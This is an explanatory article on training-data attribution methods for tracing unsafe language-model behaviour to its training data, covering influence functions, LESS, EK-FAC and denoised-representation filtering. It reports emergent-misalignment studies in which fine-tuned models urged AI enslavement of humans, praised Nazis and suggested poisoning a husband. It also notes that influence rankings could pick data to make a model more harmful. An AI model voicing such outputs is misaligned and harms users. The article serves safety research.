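# Tracing unsafe AI behavior to its training data and correcting it

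## What it means to trace a behavior to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples, or groups of them, contributed to a machine-learning model's behavior. Its core mathematics comes from robust statistics, which studies how much single data points can change a result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning. Researchers have since applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and in particular to unwanted behavior such as harmful advice, flattery, deception and prejudice. A developer who knows which data caused an unwanted behavior can change the data and train the model again.

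### The insecure-code case

Early in 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a case in which reading the data would not have been enough. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT; that is, they trained the finished model further on a small specialized dataset. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the dataset held 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with a security hole, and nothing in the text marked the code as unsafe.

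The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But in response to unrelated questions, it also proposed that AIs enslave humans, praised Nazis and, when a user complained about their husband, recommended muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley said the team discovered the effect by accident. They named it emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data.

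The comparison runs matter as much as the main result. Evans (2025), in the conference talk *Emergent Misalignment*, reported no misalignment when the team trained on secure code instead, and practically none when the user in the data asked for insecure code and gave a reason. So the misalignment depended on insecure code being provided without disclosure in response to an innocent request. The model still refused most openly harmful requests, so the misalignment was not simply a willingness to comply with them.

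*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), then showed that training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. The researchers generated wrong answers to 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every one of these datasets had this effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones, perhaps in part because the graders set absurd replies aside as incoherent. About a year after its first report, Betley's team published a study that added robustness checks. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI*, judged the later study's method sound and noted that it tests datasets besides insecure code.

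A careful reviewer could have predicted from the 6,000 examples that the model would write bad code, but probably not what it would say about Nazis. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, warn companies that sell fine-tuning as a service that the problem can be hard to detect from the data alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a difference between the words that describe the training task ("producing insecure code") and those that describe the effect ("being generally evil"). Evans tentatively suggests that because an honest assistant would rarely write such code and a malicious one often would, each training step makes the assistant a little more malicious, and that no example in the set counteracts this.

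### Training stages and what counts as an example

A language model passes through several kinds of training, and "a training example" means something different in each.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and an example is a stretch of that text. All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where an example is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. Developers often compute the error only on the answer, so the prompt serves as context. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer marked as better and an answer marked as worse. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, so a pair of acceptable answers can still teach something bad if the wrong one is marked as better.

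In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, known as rollouts, instead of imitating written answers. A grader gives each rollout a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. Each training example is a rollout together with its reward. This complicates attribution, because the rollouts do not exist before training starts and so cannot be read in advance. Removing an early rollout also changes the model, and therefore every later rollout. Training of this kind can still produce unsafe behavior. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, it too became broadly misaligned, even though the grader supplied only a number.

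Training stages can also have opposite effects on the same behavior. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research program, follows Olmo 3, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, through all of its post-training, using 43,960 test questions that each set two values against each other. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell during preference training and hardly changed during reinforcement learning, which in Olmo's case rewarded only answers that a program could verify. The preference pairs are therefore the first place to look for why the final Olmo complies with a risky request. Methods for attributing behavior across several training stages have developed slowly. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed this as an open question and found no theoretically grounded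 attribution method for reinforcement learning.

### The counterfactual

Attribution means working out how a model's behavior would change if the model were retrained without a given training example. The target behavior, $\phi$, is a measurable quantity, such as the probability that the model gives a set of harmful answers. The example's contribution is $\phi$ for the model trained on all the data minus $\phi$ for the model trained on all the data except that example.

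Training examples caused a behavior if removing them and training again makes the behavior less common, while removing the same number of random examples does not. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behavior in a small model during reinforcement learning. He gave a bonus reward to rollouts that answered the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then removed those rollouts and trained again. In three runs, the share of test prompts that drew the nonsense answer fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. Whether examples cause a behavior also depends on what the model learned before it was trained on them. In one run, the model still gave the planted answer on about 65% of the prompts after the removal, because ten supervised examples had already taught it the association.

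Nobody can run this test for every example. The insecure-code dataset would need 6,000 retrainings, and one run per example would be weak evidence because training is partly random. Three of Nautiyal's runs with identical settings ended with the planted behavior on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, enough variation to hide the effect of any single rollout. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, train twelve times for each altered dataset to average out this noise. At that rate, the 6,000 examples would take 72,000 runs. Pretraining sets for the largest models held on the order of 100 billion sequences by mid-2024.

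Redundancy is another obstacle. If a hundred examples teach a model the same thing, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so the test assigns each a contribution near zero even though together they are the whole cause. Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of a bad-advice dataset with hardly any effect on misalignment. A practitioner interviewed for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) likewise said that the attribution of a single training sample is unlikely to be informative. Much of the work on language models therefore scores examples one at a time but tests them in groups.

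### The influence function

An influence function replaces the retraining with a derivative. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in that training objective. The influence of $z$ is the rate at which the behavior changes as $\epsilon$ grows from zero:

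$$\mathcal{I}(z)=\frac{d\phi}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

- $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss, a number that is high when a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts example $z$ badly.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of that loss: a list with one entry per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient.
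- $\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat\theta)$ is the same kind of list for the target behavior.
- $H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\nabla^2_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures curvature, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.
- $\top$ means that one multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The negative gradient of the loss on $z$ is the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ converts this into a parameter change, which is larger where the other examples constrain the parameters less. The product with $\nabla_\theta\phi$ then gives the effect of that change on the behavior. This is the influence score of $z$, and a higher score predicts that training on $z$ strengthens the behavior. Removing $z$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the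 predicted effect of removal is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$. The meaning of the sign varies in the literature. Koh and Liang take $\phi$ to be the loss on a test example, so a negative score marks an example that helped lower that loss.

A toy example shows both the idea and the error. Suppose a model is a single number fitted to ten data points by squared error, which makes it their average, and that average is 5. With the loss written as $\frac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$, the curvature is 1 and a point's influence on the average is the point's value minus 5. A point at 14 has an influence of 9, so the formula predicts that deleting it lowers the average by 0.9. The average actually drops by 1, from 5 to 4.

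The derivation holds when the parameters are exactly at the minimum and the loss is smooth and strictly convex, with one lowest point. Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest influence on one misclassified test image, they compared the formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining. The two matched closely for logistic regression, a simple model that satisfies the conditions. This is good evidence for the formula, but only weak evidence that it works for chatbots. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is too large to write down, so every application to language models approximates it or leaves it out.

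### Cause, resemblance and harmful content

An example that caused a behavior need not look like the behavior. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of a 7 that made it *less* confident that a test image was a 7. A search by pixel similarity misses these because it counts every image with the test image's label as helpful. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in later work on images. Methods that looked for similar internal representations found pictures that resembled the query more closely, but they were worse at predicting the effect of removing those pictures from the training data.

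How harmful a training example is also differs from how much it influences the model's behavior. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and ranked the examples in two ways, with the safety classifier WildGuard and with influence scores for misalignment. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence scores. Although WildGuard was better at recognizing bad advice, filtering by influence changed the trained model's misalignment at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

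A model can also learn to give harmful advice from training data that contains none. Betley's team fine-tuned a model on number sequences that included numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 1488. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested scamming and stealing.

Correctly ranking training examples by their influence on a behavior may not explain why the model learned it. After preference training, Olmo 3 began to validate the delusions of a user in psychosis. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* scores the preference pairs for this behavior. The top pair favors compliance over refusal and the bottom pair favors refusal, but the scores do not show why the first kind outweighed the second. Some example will rank highest for any behavior, so an explanation has to account for the balance of the whole dataset.

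### Looking inside the model

The influence formula works with gradients, which describe how a model would change. Other methods work with activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. At each layer the activations form a vector, a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that some directions in this space correspond to recognizable traits.

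A concept direction is a vector that represents such a trait. Directions for character traits are also called persona vectors. To build one for malice, Kaczér and colleagues have a model answer the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful. They then subtract the model's average activations under the helpful instruction from those under the evil one. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations pushes it towards the trait, and subtracting the vector does the opposite.

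Unlike building a concept direction, training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require choosing a trait first. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions, called features, are often interpretable. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and found that a "toxic persona" feature had become more active. Amplifying this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They suspect that the representation formed in pretraining, which would mean that the bad advice activated a persona the model had already learned from earlier text.

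### The case for attribution, and a reservation

Tracing is most clearly useful to safety work as a way to diagnose the cause of unsafe behavior. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* cites a case in which Anthropic researchers found that certain datasets had led the company's model Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. Once developers know the source, they can repair the data. They can also leave the data alone and train the behavior away, which can take few examples. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 benign examples. This weakens the case for tracing as a repair tool, but some of the case remains, because corrective training starts only after someone notices the fault, and the next model trained on the original data can develop the same fault.

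Predicting a harmful change before training would be more useful than tracing it afterward, but the evidence that this can be done is weaker. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tries to predict how a model's values will shift using only the dataset and the untrained model. One test used a dataset of buggy code that a human reviewer would have passed. A method that compared texts by meaning failed because it detected only ordinary programming questions, while a method based on activations predicted the shift moderately well. The paper calls its overall results somewhat inconclusive and tentatively attributes this to its simple approximations. It also notes that many values rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, so some of the apparent success may come from predicting that tendency alone.

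Tools that find influential training data also help developers build more capable models. Cheng and colleagues made this point in a June 2024 report for the research group Convergence Analysis, on a question first commissioned by the Future of Life Foundation. Developers who know which examples matter can train smaller models on less data, which the researchers counted as a clear negative because they linked greater capability to greater risk. They weighed this against potentially large benefits for alignment, comparable to those of research into models' internal mechanisms, and only marginal benefits for society at large. They expected the alignment benefits to outweigh the harm in the long run, but acknowledged that this conclusion depends on how much weight each effect is given. They also expected accurate attribution on the largest models within two to five years, and thought that companies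 would mostly keep it to themselves because using it in public would expose their training data.

When Paulo and colleagues trained on a selected 5% of a bad-advice dataset, the misalignment rate reached 60%, compared with 20% for a different 5%. Someone who wanted a harmful model could use the ranking behind that selection to decide which data to keep. Using the same procedure to improve mathematical skill would be ordinary capabilities research.

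## Defining the behavior to be traced

An influence score is always relative to one target behavior $\phi$, so the choice of $\phi$ determines which training examples rank highest. A developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users must first define flattery as something computable. Influence functions need a differentiable number, one that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, because the formula uses its gradient (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026, *Concept Influence*). Methods based on activations instead need a direction in the model's activations.

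The usual targets consist of log-probabilities, because the probability that the model assigns to a given text changes smoothly with the parameters. Some natural definitions, such as the number of harmful answers in a fixed test, are unsuitable because they don't change smoothly. A tiny change in the parameters either leaves an answer as it was or swaps one word for another, so the count either stays the same or jumps.

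### From one answer to a contrast

The simplest target is the log-probability of one harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\phi(\theta)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. Every token adds a term, so both "the" and the name of the poison count. A training example scores high if it makes this exact wording more likely, for whatever reason.

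Averaging over $m$ harmful answers reduces the weight of any one answer's wording:

$$\phi(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x_j)$$

The average still keeps whatever the answers have in common, including features unrelated to harm. If all the answers give medical advice in English, ordinary English medical text can also score high.

A contrast compares a harmful answer with a harmless answer to the same prompt:

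$$\phi(\theta)=\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmless}}\mid x)$$

Training text that makes both answers more likely by the same amount now scores zero. If the two answers begin with the same words, those words cancel because their terms in the two sums are identical. The contrast works best when the answers differ mainly in whether they are harmful. If one is a page of instructions and the other a one-line refusal, the target also measures length, and harmless examples that teach the model to write long answers will look like causes of harm.

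### Answers weighted by a judge

Instead of writing such pairs by hand, Paulo and colleagues used the misaligned model's own answers. They sampled 10 answers to each of their 44 test questions and had another language model, Qwen 3 32B, judge each one on a scale from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). From each score they subtracted the average score for that question, and the result became the answer's weight. Written as a formula, with $s_{qk}$ for the score of answer $k$ to question $q$ and $\bar{s}_q$ for the question's average, the target is

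$$\phi(\theta)=\sum_{q}\sum_{k}\,(s_{qk}-\bar{s}_q)\,\log p_\theta(y_{qk}\mid q)$$

Suppose a question has four answers with scores of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The mean is 5, so the weights are −4, −3, 3 and 4. On this scale $\phi$ rises as the aligned answers become more likely. Reversing the signs of the weights gives a target for misalignment.

The weights add up to zero, and this removes what the answers share. Let $c$ be the part of the gradient that all four answers have in common, such as the part that comes from writing English or giving advice. Let $h$ be the additional part in the two harmful answers and $a$ the additional part in the two aligned ones. The gradient of the target is then

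$$-4(c+h)-3(c+h)+3(c+a)+4(c+a)=7(a-h)$$

With the raw scores as weights, the weighted sum would be $20c+3h+17a$. The shared part, $c$, would have the largest coefficient, and the harmful answers would be added with the same sign as the aligned ones.

Subtracting each question's own average score, rather than one average for all questions, keeps the question's topic out of the target. With a single average, if a question about poisons drew mostly low scores and a question about recipes mostly high ones, nearly every answer about poisons would get a negative weight, and the topic would become part of the target. But when scores are centered within each question, a question contributes nothing if all its answers get the same score, so the method needs a model that misbehaves some of the time. Centering also can't remove a feature that correlates with the score among answers to the same question.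 For example, if the harmful answers tend to be shorter, shortness becomes part of the target.

Paulo and colleagues liken their target to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The likeness explains why the judge itself need not be differentiable. A single verdict jumps, but the model's *expected* score is smooth, and a standard identity gives its gradient:

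$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(s(y)-\beta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid q)\big]$$

This holds for any constant $\beta$. If we replace $\beta$ with the question's average score, the weighted answers estimate the gradient on the right, up to a constant factor. The resulting influence scores predict how each training example shifts the judge's average verdict, which is much closer to what a developer wants to know than the probability of one particular sentence.

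One worry is that the same questions are used both to define the target and to measure whether the attribution worked. Paulo and colleagues built a target from only half of the questions and got the same results on the full set, but this is a lenient check because the full set includes that half. More convincingly, they found that targets built from one type of question, such as everyday interpersonal advice, transferred reasonably well to other types, such as questions about the model's persona and worldview.

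### Shared words instead of a shared trait

Kowal and colleagues argue that targets built on a single answer tend to retrieve training text that superficially resembles that answer, even when the developer is looking for a trait such as sycophancy. Sycophantic replies take many forms, so one answer cannot represent them all.

Akyürek and colleagues (2022) looked for the training text behind a model's factual knowledge and found that BM25, a formula that search engines use to match words, could rival or beat influence-based methods. Han and colleagues (2020) found that the most influential examples in language tasks often shared many words with the test input.

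Neither result proves that the scores were wrong. A text that states a fact usually contains the same names as a question about it, so word matching has an advantage on factual questions that it wouldn't have with flattery. Text with the same words may also make the answer more likely, in which case the score is correct for the chosen $\phi$ and the developer needs a different $\phi$. A third study that Kowal and colleagues cite, by Li and colleagues (2024), casts more doubt on the method itself, because in large language models it found high influence scores that corresponded to negligible changes in behavior.

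This weakness defeats much of the purpose of attribution, because a method that relies on shared vocabulary would miss the insecure-code examples, which have almost no words in common with praise for Nazis. Contrasts and judge-weighted targets reduce the problem by canceling shared wording. Kowal and colleagues instead use a concept direction as the target, so that $\phi$ measures how strongly a trait is active inside the model.

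### Long answers and the denoised-representation study

Collecting more harmful answers helps less if most of each answer is harmless. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. An answer that helps with a crime may open politely, give some background and end with an offer of further help. The few unsafe tokens have unusually large gradients, but the answer's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, and the many neutral tokens outweigh the unsafe ones. The target then resembles ordinary assistant text, and so do the training examples that attribution retrieves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also describes attribution by parameter gradients as too noisy for unwanted behavior, and proposes using gradients of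 the model's internal representations instead.

The first version of Pan and colleagues' study used verified unsafe training examples as the target instead of the model's own answers. The team screened more than 40,000 training examples with a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which flagged fewer than 200, and people then discarded the false alarms. The team scored every training example by its gradient similarity to the verified set. For gender bias, where the model's outputs are short, they used the outputs directly as the target.

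But verified unsafe examples also contain neutral words. The revised version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, compares training examples with a small set of unsafe target texts, using either their hidden states (the model's activations) or their gradients. Critical tokens make a target text unsafe, while neutral tokens, such as stop words or benign facts, are needed only for fluent language and add noise to the representation of the whole text. The paper's method, Denoised Representation Attribution, reduces this noise in the representations of both training examples and targets.

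For the jailbreak experiments in the first version, the team hid a few unsafe examples among 41,573 harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset. One experiment used unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real user interactions, and the other used examples from XSTest-Response, a set of labeled model answers.

| | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts with unsafe answers | 97 | 65 |
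| Unsafe prompts with safe answers | 127 | 121 |
| Unsafe prompts kept for testing | 30 | 20 |

The safe answers to unsafe prompts make the task harder, because a method that relies on topic would flag them too. By these counts, the unsafe examples made up about 0.2% of the training data, although the paper reports a share below 0.025%.

Pan and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's moderation service, two classifiers (Llama-Guard-3-8B and WildGuard) and GradSafe, which examines gradients in the parameters most important for safety. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a ranking places nearly all the unsafe examples above the safe ones. In the first version of the paper, their method beat the best existing methods by up to 7.5% on jailbreaks and up to 44.1% on gender bias. The gender bias margin may be so large partly because moderation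 classifiers look for predefined kinds of toxic content and are unlikely to flag a stereotype about occupations. The revised version also reports better results than the leading methods on both tasks.

The team also retrained models to test whether the examples caused the unsafe behavior, since detection alone can't show this. Llama-3-8B, trained on the full mixture, gave unsafe answers to about 93% of the ToxicChat test prompts, far more than after training on the harmless conversations alone. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining made the models safer across the experiments. But one experiment used 30 test prompts and the other used 20, so a single answer changes the result by three to five percentage points.

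A separate benchmark, *DATE-LM* (2025), provides some support. For each method, it removed the 30 training examples ranked most unsafe and retrained the model. In one setting, removal based on LESS, a gradient-similarity method, improved safety more than removal based on WildGuard. The benchmark averaged these results over five inference runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers but not in its training.

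The first version still relies on a classifier to find the initial examples. If the classifier misses every instance of a new kind of harm, there are no examples to build a target from. Pan and colleagues suggest user reports and manual inspection of a small part of the data as other sources.

### Vague and unknown behaviors

Some traits have no typical example that a user could report. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven broad habits of a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3, such as giving both sides of every question. They defined each habit with 100 test questions and a rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used to grade the answers. The rubric for validating users' feelings ran from −5, for an answer that dealt only with the facts, to +5, for one that prominently told users their feelings were valid.

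They also used the rubric to find a direction in the model's activations. They had a larger Olmo model write answers that would earn +5 and answers that would earn −5, then trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. Each training document's score was how far it lay along the resulting direction.

A rubric can measure something other than the intended trait. Rosser and Lee compared the fine-tuned model with its predecessor, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant and often went off topic. Early versions of the test marked the predecessor down for this, so they rewrote the judge's instructions. They then had the judge separately rate whether each response was a usable assistant answer. Only 14.5% of the predecessor's responses scored above zero on this scale, compared with 49% for the fine-tuned model. When they counted only usable answers, or started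 the predecessor's reasoning with "Okay,", the gap between the two models shrank for every habit and disappeared for some. For those habits, the original comparison had mostly measured whether the model behaved like a chatbot. A reasonable gap remained for bold formatting, refusals and validating feelings.

The definition can also shift between testing for the behavior and scoring the training data. In one of Rosser and Lee's methods, a language model read each training document and rated its indirect influence on the behavior. Their sample prompt, for validating feelings, told the model to look for signs such as deference to authority and compliance with flawed premises. A text can validate someone's feelings without showing either. This mismatch might partly explain why they found that removing the top-scored documents mostly worked no better than removing random ones, except for refusals.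 It can't be the whole explanation, because methods that didn't use the prompt did no better.

Deception is harder to define than any of these habits. A false answer is deceptive only if the model could have given the true one, and a judge who reads only the text can't tell a lie from a mistake. One way to tell them apart is to start with questions that the model answers correctly under neutral conditions, then add a reason to mislead the user. If the answer becomes false, the false and true answers to the modified prompt form a contrast of the kind described above. The behavior defined this way includes only lies that the added reason can provoke.

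When researchers don't know what behavior to look for, they have to find one before they can search for its cause. Rosser and Lee asked their model a broad range of questions and picked behaviors that set it apart from its predecessor. Other researchers cluster the training data to find candidates. Questioning can only reveal behaviors that the questions elicit. If Betley's team had tested their model only on programming tasks, they would have found that it wrote insecure code but missed what it said about enslaving humans.

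## Scoring training examples by their gradients

Once a developer has expressed the target behavior as a number $\phi$, gradient methods score the training data in five steps:

1. Compute the target gradient $\nabla_\theta\phi$. With several target texts, average their gradients or score against each text separately.
2. Compute each training example's push on the parameters, $p(z)=-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$.
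3. Compress the gradients, which have one entry per parameter.
4. Correct for the curvature of the loss, or skip the correction to save time.
5. Combine the target gradient with each push into one influence score, and sort the examples by score.

### Dot product, cosine similarity and curvature

The simplest score is the dot product of the target gradient and the push. It estimates what one more training step on $z$ would do. A step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta+\eta\,p(z)$, and a first-order approximation gives

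$$\phi(\theta+\eta\,p(z))-\phi(\theta)\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}p(z)$$

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up such dot products over several versions of the model saved during training. The influence function instead predicts the effect of giving an example more weight in the whole training objective, so it includes a curvature term, missing from the dot product, that accounts for how strongly the other examples counteract the resulting change in the model.

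A model with two parameters shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose the target gradient is $(1,2)$, and the curvature is 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second.

| Example | Push | Dot product | Cosine similarity | With curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.45 | 1 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.125 |

The dot product ranks A first because A's push is long, although only part of it points along the target gradient. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so only direction counts, and B ranks first because it points exactly along the target gradient. The curvature correction divides the first entry of each push by 4 and the second by 1. A becomes $(1,0)$ and B becomes $(0.125,1)$, and their dot products with $(1,2)$ are 1 and 2.125.

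Cosine similarity and the curvature correction agree here, but for unrelated reasons. If the two curvatures were swapped, the corrected scores would put A ahead by 4 to 1, while the cosines would stay the same. Cosine similarity also ignores the gradient's size, so an example whose gradient pointed in B's direction but was only a hundredth as long would still score 1.0.

### LESS and the problem of length

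Language-model researchers have a practical reason to ignore gradient length. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method for selecting fine-tuning data to improve a chosen skill, found that dot products heavily favor short answers. An example's gradient is usually the average of its tokens' gradients, and in a long answer these partly cancel, making the average shorter. Selecting data by dot product produced markedly worse models, so LESS uses cosine similarity.

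LESS also accounts for Adam, the optimizer that developers usually use to fine-tune language models. Adam doesn't move the parameters straight along the gradient. It keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. The LESS score of a training example $z$ for a target text $z'$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

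Here $\theta_i$ are the parameters after the $i$-th pass through the data, $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during that pass, and $\Gamma$ is the update that Adam would compute from $z$, before its sign is reversed. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes $\Gamma$ as a preconditioned gradient, meaning one that Adam has rescaled. The rescaling works somewhat like a crude curvature correction, but it ignores interactions between parameters because it treats each one separately.

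Adam's running averages depend on earlier training, so LESS needs a warm-up run of four passes over a random 5% of the data. When Xia and colleagues skipped both the warm-up and the Adam correction, the selected data gave an average benchmark score of 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection and 49.3 for the full method.

LESS keeps the gradients small by using LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks it to 8,192 numbers. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. For about 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and storing them took 17.7 GB. After that, scoring the data for a new target took less than a minute.

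LESS scores each example on its own, so two identical examples get the same high score, as if the second copy would help as much as the first. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, unlike influence functions, does not support claims about what the model would have done without an example.

### Influence functions with EK-FAC

Large models don't reach the minimum of the loss that the influence formula assumes. Developers stop training before the loss settles, and many different parameter settings would fit the data equally well. The Hessian can then have directions of zero or negative curvature, which leave its inverse undefined or hard to interpret. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and adds a constant $\lambda$, called damping,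 to the curvature in every direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}p(z)$$

With this change, the score predicts how the behavior would shift if someone fitted $z$ a little more closely while keeping the model's outputs and parameters near their current values. It no longer predicts the result of full retraining.

The choice of damping can change the ranking. In the example above, A and B tie when $\lambda$ is 3, and A leads for any larger value, because heavy damping outweighs the differences in curvature and restores the order given by the plain dot product. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a recommended setting of a tenth of the average curvature, which would be 0.25 here and would keep B ahead.

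Like the Hessian, $G$ is far too large to store. One layer of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. That makes about 2.4 million weights, and the layer's part of $G$ alone would have 5.6 trillion entries. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent of one another and assumes that, within a layer, the incoming activations are independent of the gradients at the layer's output. The layer's curvature then splits into two small matrices with about 10 million entries in total, one for how the inputs vary together and one for how the output gradients do. EK-FAC keeps the directions given by these matrices but remeasures the curvature along each one from data, which corrects some of the error.

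One can also save computation by applying the inverse curvature once, to the target gradient, and then taking the dot product of the result with each training gradient, instead of applying it to every training gradient.

EK-FAC is still slow because the usual implementation recomputes all the training gradients for each new batch of targets. On GPT-2 small, with about 233,000 training sequences and 487 targets, Li and colleagues needed 7 hours to estimate the curvature and 20 more to score the sequences. Scoring with plain dot products took three and a half minutes once the gradients were on disk, but they filled 575 GiB, and the scores predicted the results of retraining much less well.

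For fine-tuning data, the extra effort may matter less. Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than cosine similarity at finding the bad advice that caused misalignment. They used cosine similarity for their comparison across model families because it was much faster.

Some researchers save time by scoring with only part of the network. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) left out the attention layers of a very small model, which cut the scoring time by about a quarter and the accuracy of the estimates by about a seventh. The paper presents this as an acceptable trade-off for large models.

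| Method | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Curvature | One gradient per training example |
| Cosine similarity | Curvature and the strength of the push | One gradient per training example |
| LESS | The strength of the push and most of the curvature | A warm-up run, then gradients at several points in training |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Curvature shared between layers, and the path that training took | Estimating the curvature, then new gradients for each batch of targets |

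### Storing gradients for millions of examples

A developer who wants to run many queries on the same dataset would rather compute the gradients once and store them. Random projection makes this possible by shrinking each gradient. Keeping more numbers per example improves the scores, but storage grows in proportion to that count and the size of the curvature matrix grows with its square.

LoRIF eases the compromise by using the structure of the gradients. The gradient for one layer is a matrix, and for a single token it is the product of just two vectors: the gradient at the layer's output and the layer's input. The gradient for a whole example is a sum of such products over its tokens, and Li and colleagues approximate the sum with a single product, $uv^{\top}$. A projected matrix with 32 rows and 32 columns has 1,024 entries, while $u$ and $v$ together have 64. The dot product of two compressed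 gradients is also cheap, because

$$\langle uv^{\top},\,u'v'^{\top}\rangle=(u^{\top}u')(v^{\top}v')$$

so nobody has to rebuild the full matrices. LoRIF compresses the curvature in a similar way, by keeping only the directions in which the training gradients vary most.

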